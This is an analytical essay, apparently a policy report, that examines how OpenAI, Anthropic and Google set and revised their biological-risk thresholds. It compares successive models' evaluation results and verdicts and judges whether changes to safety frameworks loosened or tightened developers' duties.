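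A high score cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, even when OpenAI considers other evidence and reports its results more fully. OpenAI could reply that it never relies on one test, and its framework does call for judgement on all the evidence. Its reporting has also improved, with the ChatGPT agent system card giving expert scores for several tests and including versions of the model that could browse the web.

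Ho and Berg describe the same asymmetry more generally. Poor results on a question set are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but good results are hard to interpret because question sets leave out so much of the real work. Question sets are therefore nearly useless for strong models, and by 2026 they had lost most of their value for rule-outs. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests, including one on facts that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio found that the earlier GPT-5.5 also did well on longer tasks, though those results were less conclusive.

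Sceptics of AI-enabled attacks make the opposite complaint, that written tests exaggerate the danger because they omit hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely address either obstacle, but reply that virologists don't generally rank hands-on skill above other obstacles and that many people already have access to laboratories.

The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support to both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on skills usually taught in person. This suggests that hands-on skill is sometimes less of a barrier than sceptics assume. But the models in the trial made little measurable difference to how many people finished, even though they did very well on written biology tests. Wrong information was also an obstacle. In the DNA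 task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly placed to notice.

Wet-lab trials alone will not settle the dispute. Ho and Berg point out that the trials can overstate uplift if the substitute task is too easy or the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would lack. They can understate it if they are too short or the participants are less determined than a real attacker. Running a trial for every model would also be impractical, because after eight weeks of testing and months of analysis, newer models may already have replaced the ones tested. Ho and Berg suggest running trials at regular intervals instead, such as every six months.

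Secrecy makes all of these tests harder to judge. Anthropic withholds some criteria and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some details could help attackers, but they don't accept that this explains every omission. For example, if Anthropic published the highest possible mark in the planning trial, readers could see whether the fivefold limit can be reached at all, and attackers would gain nothing. Ho and Berg would also trust tests by outside bodies more, noting that developers have a commercial reason to test lightly.

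Despite these objections, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They thought the tests could no longer rule out that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help. Under Anthropic's policy that was enough to justify the safeguards, even though Ho and Berg did not think the tests showed that amateurs could do this.

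## Testing whether a changed verdict came from the wording, the standard of proof or the model

In late May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although nobody had shown that it met the CBRN-3 threshold. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later, and Google reported a CBRN warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think two weeks after that, in early August. The three companies might have changed their verdicts because their models had become more dangerous, because they had reworded their thresholds, or because they had begun to act on weaker evidence.

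### Re-scoring both models under both texts

To find out whether the model, the wording or the standard of proof changed a verdict, a reader can vary one and hold the other two fixed:

1. Find the text in force on the day of each verdict.
2. Judge both models under the old text, then judge both under the new one. If neither model's result depends on the text, the wording did not cause the change.
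3. Ask whether the earlier model would have received the later verdict if the company had treated doubt in the same way both times.
4. Check that both models took the same tests with the same scoring.

The result of the third step can be hard to interpret, because a better model and a more cautious standard may change a verdict only in combination. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 60 points on an ability scale, and testers can measure a model to within five points. The earlier model scores 50 and the later one 58.

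| Model | Company acts if the score is at least 60 | Company acts if the true value could be 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 50 points | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, since 55 is the most it could be |
| Later model, 58 points | Below the threshold | Treated as above it, since it could be 63 |

Neither the better model nor the more cautious standard would have changed the verdict on its own. The new standard would have been enough if the earlier model had scored 56, and the model's improvement would have been enough if the later model had scored 62.

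Real assessments don't produce a single score with a known margin. Two models, two wordings and two standards of proof can be combined in eight ways, and a company normally publishes the verdict for only two of them. Readers have to infer the other six from how much the models differ and how the company described the earlier model.

"The model" also has to include its tools and the time it has to reason. OpenAI's o3 could already browse the web and run code. ChatGPT agent, from the same family, adds a remote visual browser, a terminal and connections to outside applications such as Google Drive. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer.

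### The text in force for each verdict

| Developer | Earlier model | Text in force | Later model | Text in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first half of 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |

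In all three cases, the sentence defining the threshold was the same on both dates. Only Anthropic issued new versions between those dates, and neither changed its definition of CBRN-3. Its system cards for the two models describe the threshold in the same words and use the same baseline, the tools available in 2023. The published wording therefore can't explain any of the three changed verdicts.

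Unpublished material might still have changed, including Anthropic's confidential list of capabilities. Companies can also paraphrase a threshold differently while its official text stays the same, as OpenAI did with High. In April, OpenAI described High as meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats. In July, it used the phrase meaningful help for a novice "to create severe biological harm", and elsewhere in the same document it included deploying the threat as well as creating it. These later paraphrases would make High harder to reach, so they can't explain why a model moved up to it.

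When OpenAI changed its wording in April 2025, its assessment of its models barely changed. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January, rated the model Medium for CBRN under the 2023 wording. The system card for deep research, a tool for researching questions on the web, then described OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI repeated that description for o3 under the new wording.

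### OpenAI from o3 to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI (2025) judged in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that neither model reached High. It found that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the added risk limited because such experts already know so much. Three months later, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the agent as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the definition.

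| Test | Human score | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of an attack | Not given | Above 20% on every stage | Above 20% on every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 40% on average | Above 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 42% median, 54% consensus | 43% in April, lower when OpenAI corrected it in July | The best of the models compared, but below 42% |
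| Tacit knowledge | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | Between the two | Between the two |
| Ten very hard questions chosen by SecureBio | At least one expert had answered each | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

o3 and ChatGPT agent scored nearly the same on OpenAI's own tests, shown in the first four rows. In April, o3 appeared to beat the median expert at correcting protocols. OpenAI then did more to exclude answers that a model could have looked up, and o3's score fell. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High even though it also scored below the median expert, whom o3 had earlier seemed to beat.

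SecureBio found a clearer difference. If ChatGPT agent had only matched o3's average 15% chance of answering each of the ten questions correctly, it would have got four or more right about once in 20 tries. But SecureBio had chosen questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows better searching but is weak evidence of greater ability in biology generally. On a sample of virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. SecureBio thought the agent performed at roughly o3's level except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it had some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker.

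OpenAI explained its verdict by writing that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a good reason not to wait for a sudden jump, since a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never see one. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in July and not in April, when it already considered its models to be on the cusp of crossing the threshold.

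A more cautious standard of proof would explain the timing better. In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, published the day before the o3 system card, OpenAI said its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, with or without safeguards. By July, the lack of definitive evidence was no longer enough to keep a model below High. An OpenAI employee said in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity organisation NTI also treated the verdict as a choice about caution, praising OpenAI for choosing High without definitive evidence and recommending the approach to other developers.

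However, OpenAI did not apply its new verdict to its earlier models. A table in the July system card labels o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology". If doubt alone were enough to rate a model High, o3 and o4-mini would be hard to exclude, because o3 had already scored above the average human on virology and above most experts on tacit knowledge. OpenAI may have thought the agent's searching justified the higher rating. It may also have applied the more cautious standard only to new products, which would have spared it from adding safeguards to models already in use.

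The safeguards may have influenced the timing. A month before the verdict, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected some successors of o3 to reach High. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold then, as BGR reported. By July, OpenAI had built a two-stage system that checked all of ChatGPT agent's traffic for dangerous biological content. A cautious verdict is much less burdensome for a company that already has the required safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it built them early because it could see its models approaching High, which is the kind of preparation a good framework should encourage.

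The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI became more cautious and that ChatGPT agent's better searching gave it a reason to act on that caution. OpenAI kept the new approach in its *GPT-5 System Card*, which treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High and cited ChatGPT agent as precedent.

### Anthropic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic also warned in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. In May it released two models together. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4 needed only ASL-2, but it could no longer rule out that the stronger Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

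| Evidence | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 2.1 times in February, 1.53 times under a later scoring guide | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long-form virology tasks | 69.7% on the February task | 55% and 63.5% on two tasks | 83% and 72% on two tasks |
| Weapons knowledge questions, out of 33, answered at least as well as experts | 18 | 17 | 17 |
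| Opinion of Deloitte's specialists | No need for ASL-3 | Not enough improvement to increase harm | Substantially more risk in parts of the acquisition pathway |

The two rounds of tests are not directly comparable because Deloitte changed its guide for marking the attack plans. The change reduced the measured uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2.1 times to 1.53 times. Under the later guide, the uplift for Opus 4 was about 65% higher than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but comparing the figures from each model's system card gives a rise of only 20%.

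Changing how testers mark a trial can also loosen a criterion without changing its number. Anthropic kept 2.8 times as the limit for acceptable uplift, even though the new guide produced a lower figure for the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans. If the old guide would have raised Opus 4's figure by the same proportion, its uplift would have been about 3.5 times, well above the limit. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the effect would have been proportional.

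The virology scores have a similar problem. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both tasks, yet Sonnet 4's scores were both below the 69.7% from February. Anthropic must therefore have changed the tasks or the scoring.

Claude Sonnet 4 provides a better comparison than anything from February. Anthropic judged it alongside Opus 4 under the same text and standard of proof, with largely the same tests, so their different verdicts must come from the models. Opus 4 gave participants more uplift and exceeded the 80% rule-in mark on one virology task, while Sonnet 4 did not come close to that mark. The comparison's one weakness is that participants in the uplift trial used an early version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

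Anthropic may also have become stricter between February and May. Uplift was below 2.8 times for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and every plan in both rounds contained critical errors. Both models beat the experts' average on SecureBio's virology questions, and Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on weapons knowledge. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that a virology score of 69.7% could not by itself rule out ASL-3, but judged the model far enough from the threshold. In May, it considered uplift of 2.53 times too close to the limit, but did not define what counted as too close.

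Anthropic's written standard of proof did not change. Since October 2024, its policy had required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the same approach for cases in which the company was unsure whether it could rule out helping a novice terrorist. He acknowledged that Anthropic was not certain Opus 4 posed that risk. The February verdict had evidently been difficult too. The results were complex, so the team that ran the tests and an internal team that reviewed its conclusions went through several extra rounds of criticism.

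Anthropic says that better test results left it unable to rule out the danger. The evidence mostly supports this. Anthropic had warned in February that its next model might need ASL-3, and one of the next two did.

The verdict on Opus 4 still did not establish that the model could help a novice build a weapon. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic calling the measure "precautionary and provisional", and Anthropic later continued to call it precautionary. A precautionary verdict can leave the original doubt unresolved, because a company with safeguards in place has less reason to pay for the expensive trials that might show whether the model needed them.

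### Google from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Deep Think

Google's *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), an English and Chinese edition of the Gemini 2.5 technical report, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than earlier Gemini models at some tested capabilities but reached no critical capability level (CCL). Google published its model card for Deep Think on 1 August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google found that Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1.

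The two findings don't conflict, because an alert is only a warning that a model may be near a CCL. The Decoder exaggerated when it wrote that Deep Think had crossed "a critical threshold".

The alert most likely came from a more capable model. Google reviewed Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from its earlier models, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework called for testing any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The Decoder said the CBRN alert meant that Deep Think might have enough technical knowledge to significantly help attackers with few resources. More reasoning time could plausibly have improved its answers to complicated technical questions, even if the underlying model had learned little new biology.

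The standard of proof may also have contributed. Google said only that the model may have reached the alert threshold, which is only a warning, so it reported the danger while considerable doubt remained. The framework gives no figure for this threshold. Without one, and without comparable results for both models, readers can't tell whether Deep Think was far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two models fell just on either side of the threshold.

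### Whether dropping the expert alternative mattered

Until April 2025, a model could also reach OpenAI's High threshold by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. OpenAI then dropped that criterion, which mattered only if some model would have met it.

OpenAI rated some models Medium, including o3-mini, while the expert alternative was still in force, so it must have judged that they did not meet that alternative. Outsiders may disagree with those judgements, but the later wording can't have influenced them.

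The question is harder to answer for o3, the first model OpenAI assessed under the new text. None of the four biological tests in its system card covers designing novel threats. OpenAI found that o3 could help experts reproduce a known threat, which would have put the model at Medium under the old text but doesn't show whether it could help with new ones.

The best evidence comes from ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had specialists from Signature Science test whether a version without safeguards could help create novel biological threats. They rated none of the interactions Critical, but this rating alone is inconclusive because Critical required a "highly dangerous" novel threat and the old expert alternative did not. They also found that the model could summarise published work on novel threats but did not give significant uplift in designing feasible, dangerous ones. If ChatGPT agent could not give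 that uplift, o3 probably couldn't either, because the agent matched or exceeded o3 on most of the published tests.

OpenAI's public statements from the time agree with this result. In *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, Nolan (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that AI was not yet creating completely new biological threats. He was more worried about models helping people copy what experts already knew.

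Removing the expert alternative therefore probably changed no verdict up to July 2025, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI summarised the specialists' work in a few sentences and did not say how many scenarios they tried. A model might also help with a novel threat too weak for the specialists to call dangerous, and the old wording would have included that case.

OpenAI still considered experts when it designed safeguards. Its threat model for ChatGPT agent included giving experts direct help with known threats as an additional concern, and OpenAI put protections in place before release, although no threshold required it to.

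### The 2026 verdicts on CB-2

A company could also keep a verdict unchanged by rewording a threshold, raising it as models improve so that each new model stays below it. Anthropic's thresholds for helping skilled attackers are the clearest case to check, because the company rewrote them twice in 2026 and still found that its models had not crossed them.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the safety level associated with helping state programmes. An expert who questioned the model for two days found some uplift in at least one area, but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. It averaged 0.45 on SecureBio's creative biology questions, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference well within the reported margins of error.

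By 2026 Anthropic's models were much more capable. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview below CB-2 under the February wording and Claude Opus 4.8 below it under the May wording. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two weeks after the May revision took effect, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

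The table compares that finding with each definition.

| Definition | Help required | Would Mythos 5 without safeguards meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4, main sentence, March 2025 | Substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme | Probably |
| CBRN-4, appendix, March 2025 | Raises entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state team | Unclear |
| CB-2, February 2026 | Significant help with a novel weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 | Enough help, but unclear for which weapons |
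| CB-2, May 2026 | Replaces a scarce specialist across the whole task | No, according to Anthropic |

The main sentence of CBRN-4 is the easiest of these to meet. "Substantially" and "significantly" mean nearly the same thing, and there is no obvious reason a model that helps a well-resourced group would be useless to a moderately resourced state programme. CBRN-4 also covered known weapons, so the uplift would count even if it only made existing methods much faster. On this reading, Mythos 5 would have crossed the 2025 threshold, and the new wording kept it below the current one. The revision came shortly before the June verdict, which makes this explanation more tempting but doesn't show why Anthropic made the change.

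Anthropic's best defence is that it always meant the standard to be world-class expertise, as the 2025 appendix and Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview both suggest. If it applied that standard throughout, Mythos 5 may have fallen short of every version of the threshold, even though it gave significant help.

Anthropic called the May wording a clarification. It also argued, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, that the models it had found below the old threshold would fall below the new one for the same reasons. This is plausible for Mythos Preview, because those reasons included the model's weak scientific judgement, which would also prevent it from replacing a leading specialist.

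But Anthropic's argument addresses only whether a model below the old threshold would also be below the new one. The important question for Mythos 5 is the reverse. A model below the new threshold might still have met the old one, because the February wording required only significant help, not a replacement for a specialist. ConductAtlas also points out that Anthropic made this interpretation alone and reused its earlier arguments without repeating the analysis.

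In February 2026 Anthropic also changed its standard of proof, moving from requiring strong evidence to rule out a threshold towards overall assessments of risk. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the same change. If Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 under the 2025 wording and standard of proof, its own report of significant uplift would have made CBRN-4 very hard to rule out. Version 3.0 changed the threshold and the approach to evidence together, so readers can't tell from the public record how much each contributed.

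The answer is even less certain for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Both scored well on parts of a virology task, and Mythos Preview saved specialists time on chemical weapons questions, but such tests don't show how much either model would speed up a state programme.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

The table gives the best-supported answer for each case and the evidence that would confirm or overturn it.

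| Case | Best-supported answer | Status | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published wording in the three changes of 2025 | It caused none of them | Settled | None needed |
| OpenAI, o3 to ChatGPT agent | A more cautious standard of proof, combined with a modest improvement in the model | Likely | OpenAI's assessment of o3 under the July standard |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | A more capable model | Likely | Scores for both models on the same virology tasks |
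| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Deep Think | A more capable model | Likely | The alert threshold and both models' results |
| OpenAI models rated Medium before April 2025 | In OpenAI's judgement, they did not meet the expert alternative | Settled | None needed |
| OpenAI models from April to July 2025 | The missing expert alternative changed no verdict | Likely | A test of o3 on novel threats |
| Claude Mythos 5 and CBRN-4 | It probably met the main sentence, but may not have met the appendix | Undecidable | An assessment against the full 2025 definition |
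| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and CBRN-4 | None | Undecidable | A trial with teams of trained biologists |

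## Judging whether a revision loosened or tightened developers' duties

A developer's duty has four parts: the threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold, the exceptions, and the people who decide. A company can lower a threshold so that it covers more models and still weaken its duty by changing one of the other three parts.

Suppose a company releases ten models. Without safeguards, eight of them would each add one unit of risk, and the two strongest would each add 50. The company then replaces its policy.

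| Policy | Models covered | Risk that safeguards remove | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | The two strongest | 95% | 8 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 = 13 |
| New | All ten | 80% | 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 10 = 21.6 |

The new threshold covers five times as many models, but the policy leaves about two-thirds more risk. Exceptions and decision rights are harder to quantify because their effect depends on how often people use them.

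### OpenAI's rule for releasing a model

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI restated this rule in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, it replaced the rule with one that lets it release a model that scores High once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

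The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rule already allowed models that scored High before safeguards if the safeguards brought the score down to Medium. OpenAI even noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might be enough to lower the score.

The bigger change is in how OpenAI checks that the safeguards work. In its 2025 change log, OpenAI called its earlier method of repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place "flawed", and the criticism is fair. A model that refuses every test question scores Low, even if an attacker could get past the refusals in an afternoon. A capability test also can't measure the benefit of banning suspicious accounts. OpenAI now has to list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, measure how well that safeguard works and estimate the risk that remains.

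In exchange, OpenAI gave up a fixed ceiling of Medium risk. Medium had a published definition, so an outsider could ask whether a determined user of the released product could still get High-level help, but "sufficiently minimize" has no such definition. OpenAI said the revision brought "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The documentation requirements are stronger, but the objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still holds because OpenAI set no level of assurance that the documentation must reach.

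OpenAI also dropped or weakened several smaller commitments and added others.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during training if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Third parties test models if OpenAI thinks it warranted, available and feasible |
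| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards |
| Reports to the board | Monthly by default | The board's safety committee can ask for them |
| Changes to the framework | A written case with evidence for and against | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Report on safeguards | None | Required for models that cross a threshold |
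| Security at High | Examples of what might be needed | A list of required practices |
| Suspected violations | No procedure | Any employee can report one, and OpenAI will investigate |

Most of the loosening concerns regular checks by people outside the team that built the model, and most of the tightening concerns the safeguards themselves. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would publish its Safeguards Reports with each new model, but the framework commits OpenAI only to publishing information about the safeguards on models above High, which it may redact or summarise.

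### Who decides at OpenAI

In both versions, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only recommends, and OpenAI wrote both times that the group could not "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. In a small change, the 2025 text no longer mentions leadership consulting the board when it appoints the group's members.

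Coggins and colleagues, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), objected that the framework allows the chief executive to release models with dangerous capabilities. The text does allow this, but the 2023 framework gave the chief executive the same power, so the objection applies to OpenAI's whole approach and doesn't show that the 2025 revision loosened it. Mowshowitz had already observed that the first version "relies upon honoring its spirit".

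OpenAI's 2023 framework required a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests, keep the scores up to date and write the monthly reports. The 2025 framework assigns no duties to a team of that name. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute in August 2026 over whether the team still existed. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Whichever account is right, dissolving the team would not have breached the 2025 framework.

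### What a halt at Critical means

In 2023, OpenAI committed that by the time a model reached Critical, it would have enough safeguards in place to reduce the remaining risk to High. It also required dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless told to. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

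Read alone, the new sentence would let development resume as soon as OpenAI had specified the safeguards it needed, even if it had not built them. But elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so a plan alone should not be enough. The safest reading is that development stops until there is a plan, then continues only with the planned safeguards in place.

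No model has reached Critical for biology, but the requirement to halt development is worded almost identically for cyberattacks, and that version has been tested with OpenAI's Astra model. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra in August 2026, it said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

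By 18 August, some Astra training and tests already met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused, according to OpenAI. The company estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI released the model in September, and its *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model among the protections. The duty therefore slowed OpenAI's work and added to its expenses, but the Critical designation did not prevent the model's release.

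In April 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when Astra became the first model to reach that level, so Astra came under rules that OpenAI had expected to replace by then. The same could happen if a model reaches Critical in biology before OpenAI finishes the rewrite it announced in August.

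### When a rival has weaker safeguards

One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, on the reasoning that attackers will use whichever dangerous model is easiest to get. If an unguarded model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one inconvenience researchers and prevent few attacks. But the worse the rival behaves, the less any weakening by OpenAI seems to matter. For example, if looser safeguards raised the risk added by OpenAI's model from one unit to five, that increase would seem smaller the more risk the rival's model already added.

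| Situation | Total with strict safeguards | Total with looser ones | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | 1 | 5 | 400% |
| A rival's model adds 100 units | 101 | 105 | About 4% |

The same four units look alarming in the first row and negligible in the second. If several companies reasoned this way one after another, each could call its own addition small. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but it makes the minimum level of protection depend on the least careful developer. OpenAI also doesn't say it would restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

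OpenAI also has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it makes its ordinary judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. This passage is less noticeable than the formal adjustment clause but may matter more, because the clause's conditions, including the public announcement, do not apply to it. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

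Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did. In 2023 it allowed for loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it said more broadly that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to stay safer than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is the loosest of the three clauses because it names no triggering event and no condition the company must then meet.

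### Anthropic's tests and its burden of proof

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a written case. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards because it replaced specific commitments with general descriptions.

Anthropic's account of its first year supports both sides. Anthropic reported several cases in which it had not fully met version 1.0:

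- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability.
- Tests in one area were not designed to leave the promised sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the buffer. Doubling the interval after missing a deadline by three days invites suspicion, but rushing does make tests worse, which was Anthropic's reason for the change.

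A better argument for version 2.0 is that it put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 might have passed a fixed test, since its uplift in the planning trial was below the limit of 2.8, but under version 2.0 Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards once it could not make a written case that the model didn't need them.

Insiders still judge the case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, before going ahead. Anthropic doesn't say in that passage that either body must approve.

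### The next level and the insiders

In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold and dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It replaced this with a general commitment to re-evaluate all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change had a practical effect two months later, when Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards without having said what ASL-4 would consist of.

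Anthropic still had to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it, but this deadline was much later than the old one. Under the old promise, the company would have had to settle the next set of rules before knowing which of its models they would apply to.

Version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard, took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

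Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The policy still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but after the change this covers only employees who cannot get access to those systems and are therefore least able to steal the model.

The timing looks bad because Anthropic narrowed its security requirement just before it first had to show that it met the requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether its security would have failed under the earlier wording. If it had, version 2.1 would have required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If Anthropic couldn't put those in place, it would have had to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security, and pause the training of any model at least as capable.

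ASL-3 still required more than ASL-2. Its security had to stop terrorist groups, organised criminals and corporate spies, whereas ASL-2 security only had to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic expected this security work to occupy 5 to 10% of its staff. The company also had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the released product.

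### Separating plans from recommendations

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic separated the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It put its detailed safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and promised regular Risk Reports.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a pause in training in some circumstances if safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause "even if not required". This clarification adds no duty, because every company is already free to pause.

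The change also applies to models that could help skilled attackers. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require both the ASL-4 deployment standard and the ASL-4 security standard. It had written little about either, except that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by state-level attackers. At CB-2, Anthropic's own obligations now come from its plans, and stronger measures may be only recommendations to the industry.

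| Question | ASL-4 at CBRN-4, 2025 | Measures at CB-2, since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How firm is the duty? | Anthropic expected to require the standard | Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends to everyone |
| How detailed is it? | One sentence on security, with more to follow | Goals in a roadmap, which change as Anthropic meets or replaces them |
| When must it be ready? | Before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | No automatic pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead |

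The roadmap contains more than ASL-4, which had almost no content, but it binds Anthropic less. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had completed two of the roadmap's goals, launching some ambitious research projects and producing an internal report on data retention. Goals of this kind show progress, but they don't prevent the company from releasing a model.

Supporters of the rewrite can reasonably argue that one company alone can't make the world safe from a capability its competitors also have, and that an honest plan is better than a promise the company would break under pressure. But outsiders lose the only commitment that would have hurt Anthropic to keep.

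### Who checks Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has since strengthened outside review in small steps, though some changes weakened it. Anthropic's published version history lists each of these changes.

| Version | Change | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust must receive regular briefings | Stronger |
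| 3.4, July 2026 | Public reports must indicate where Anthropic removed material | Stronger |
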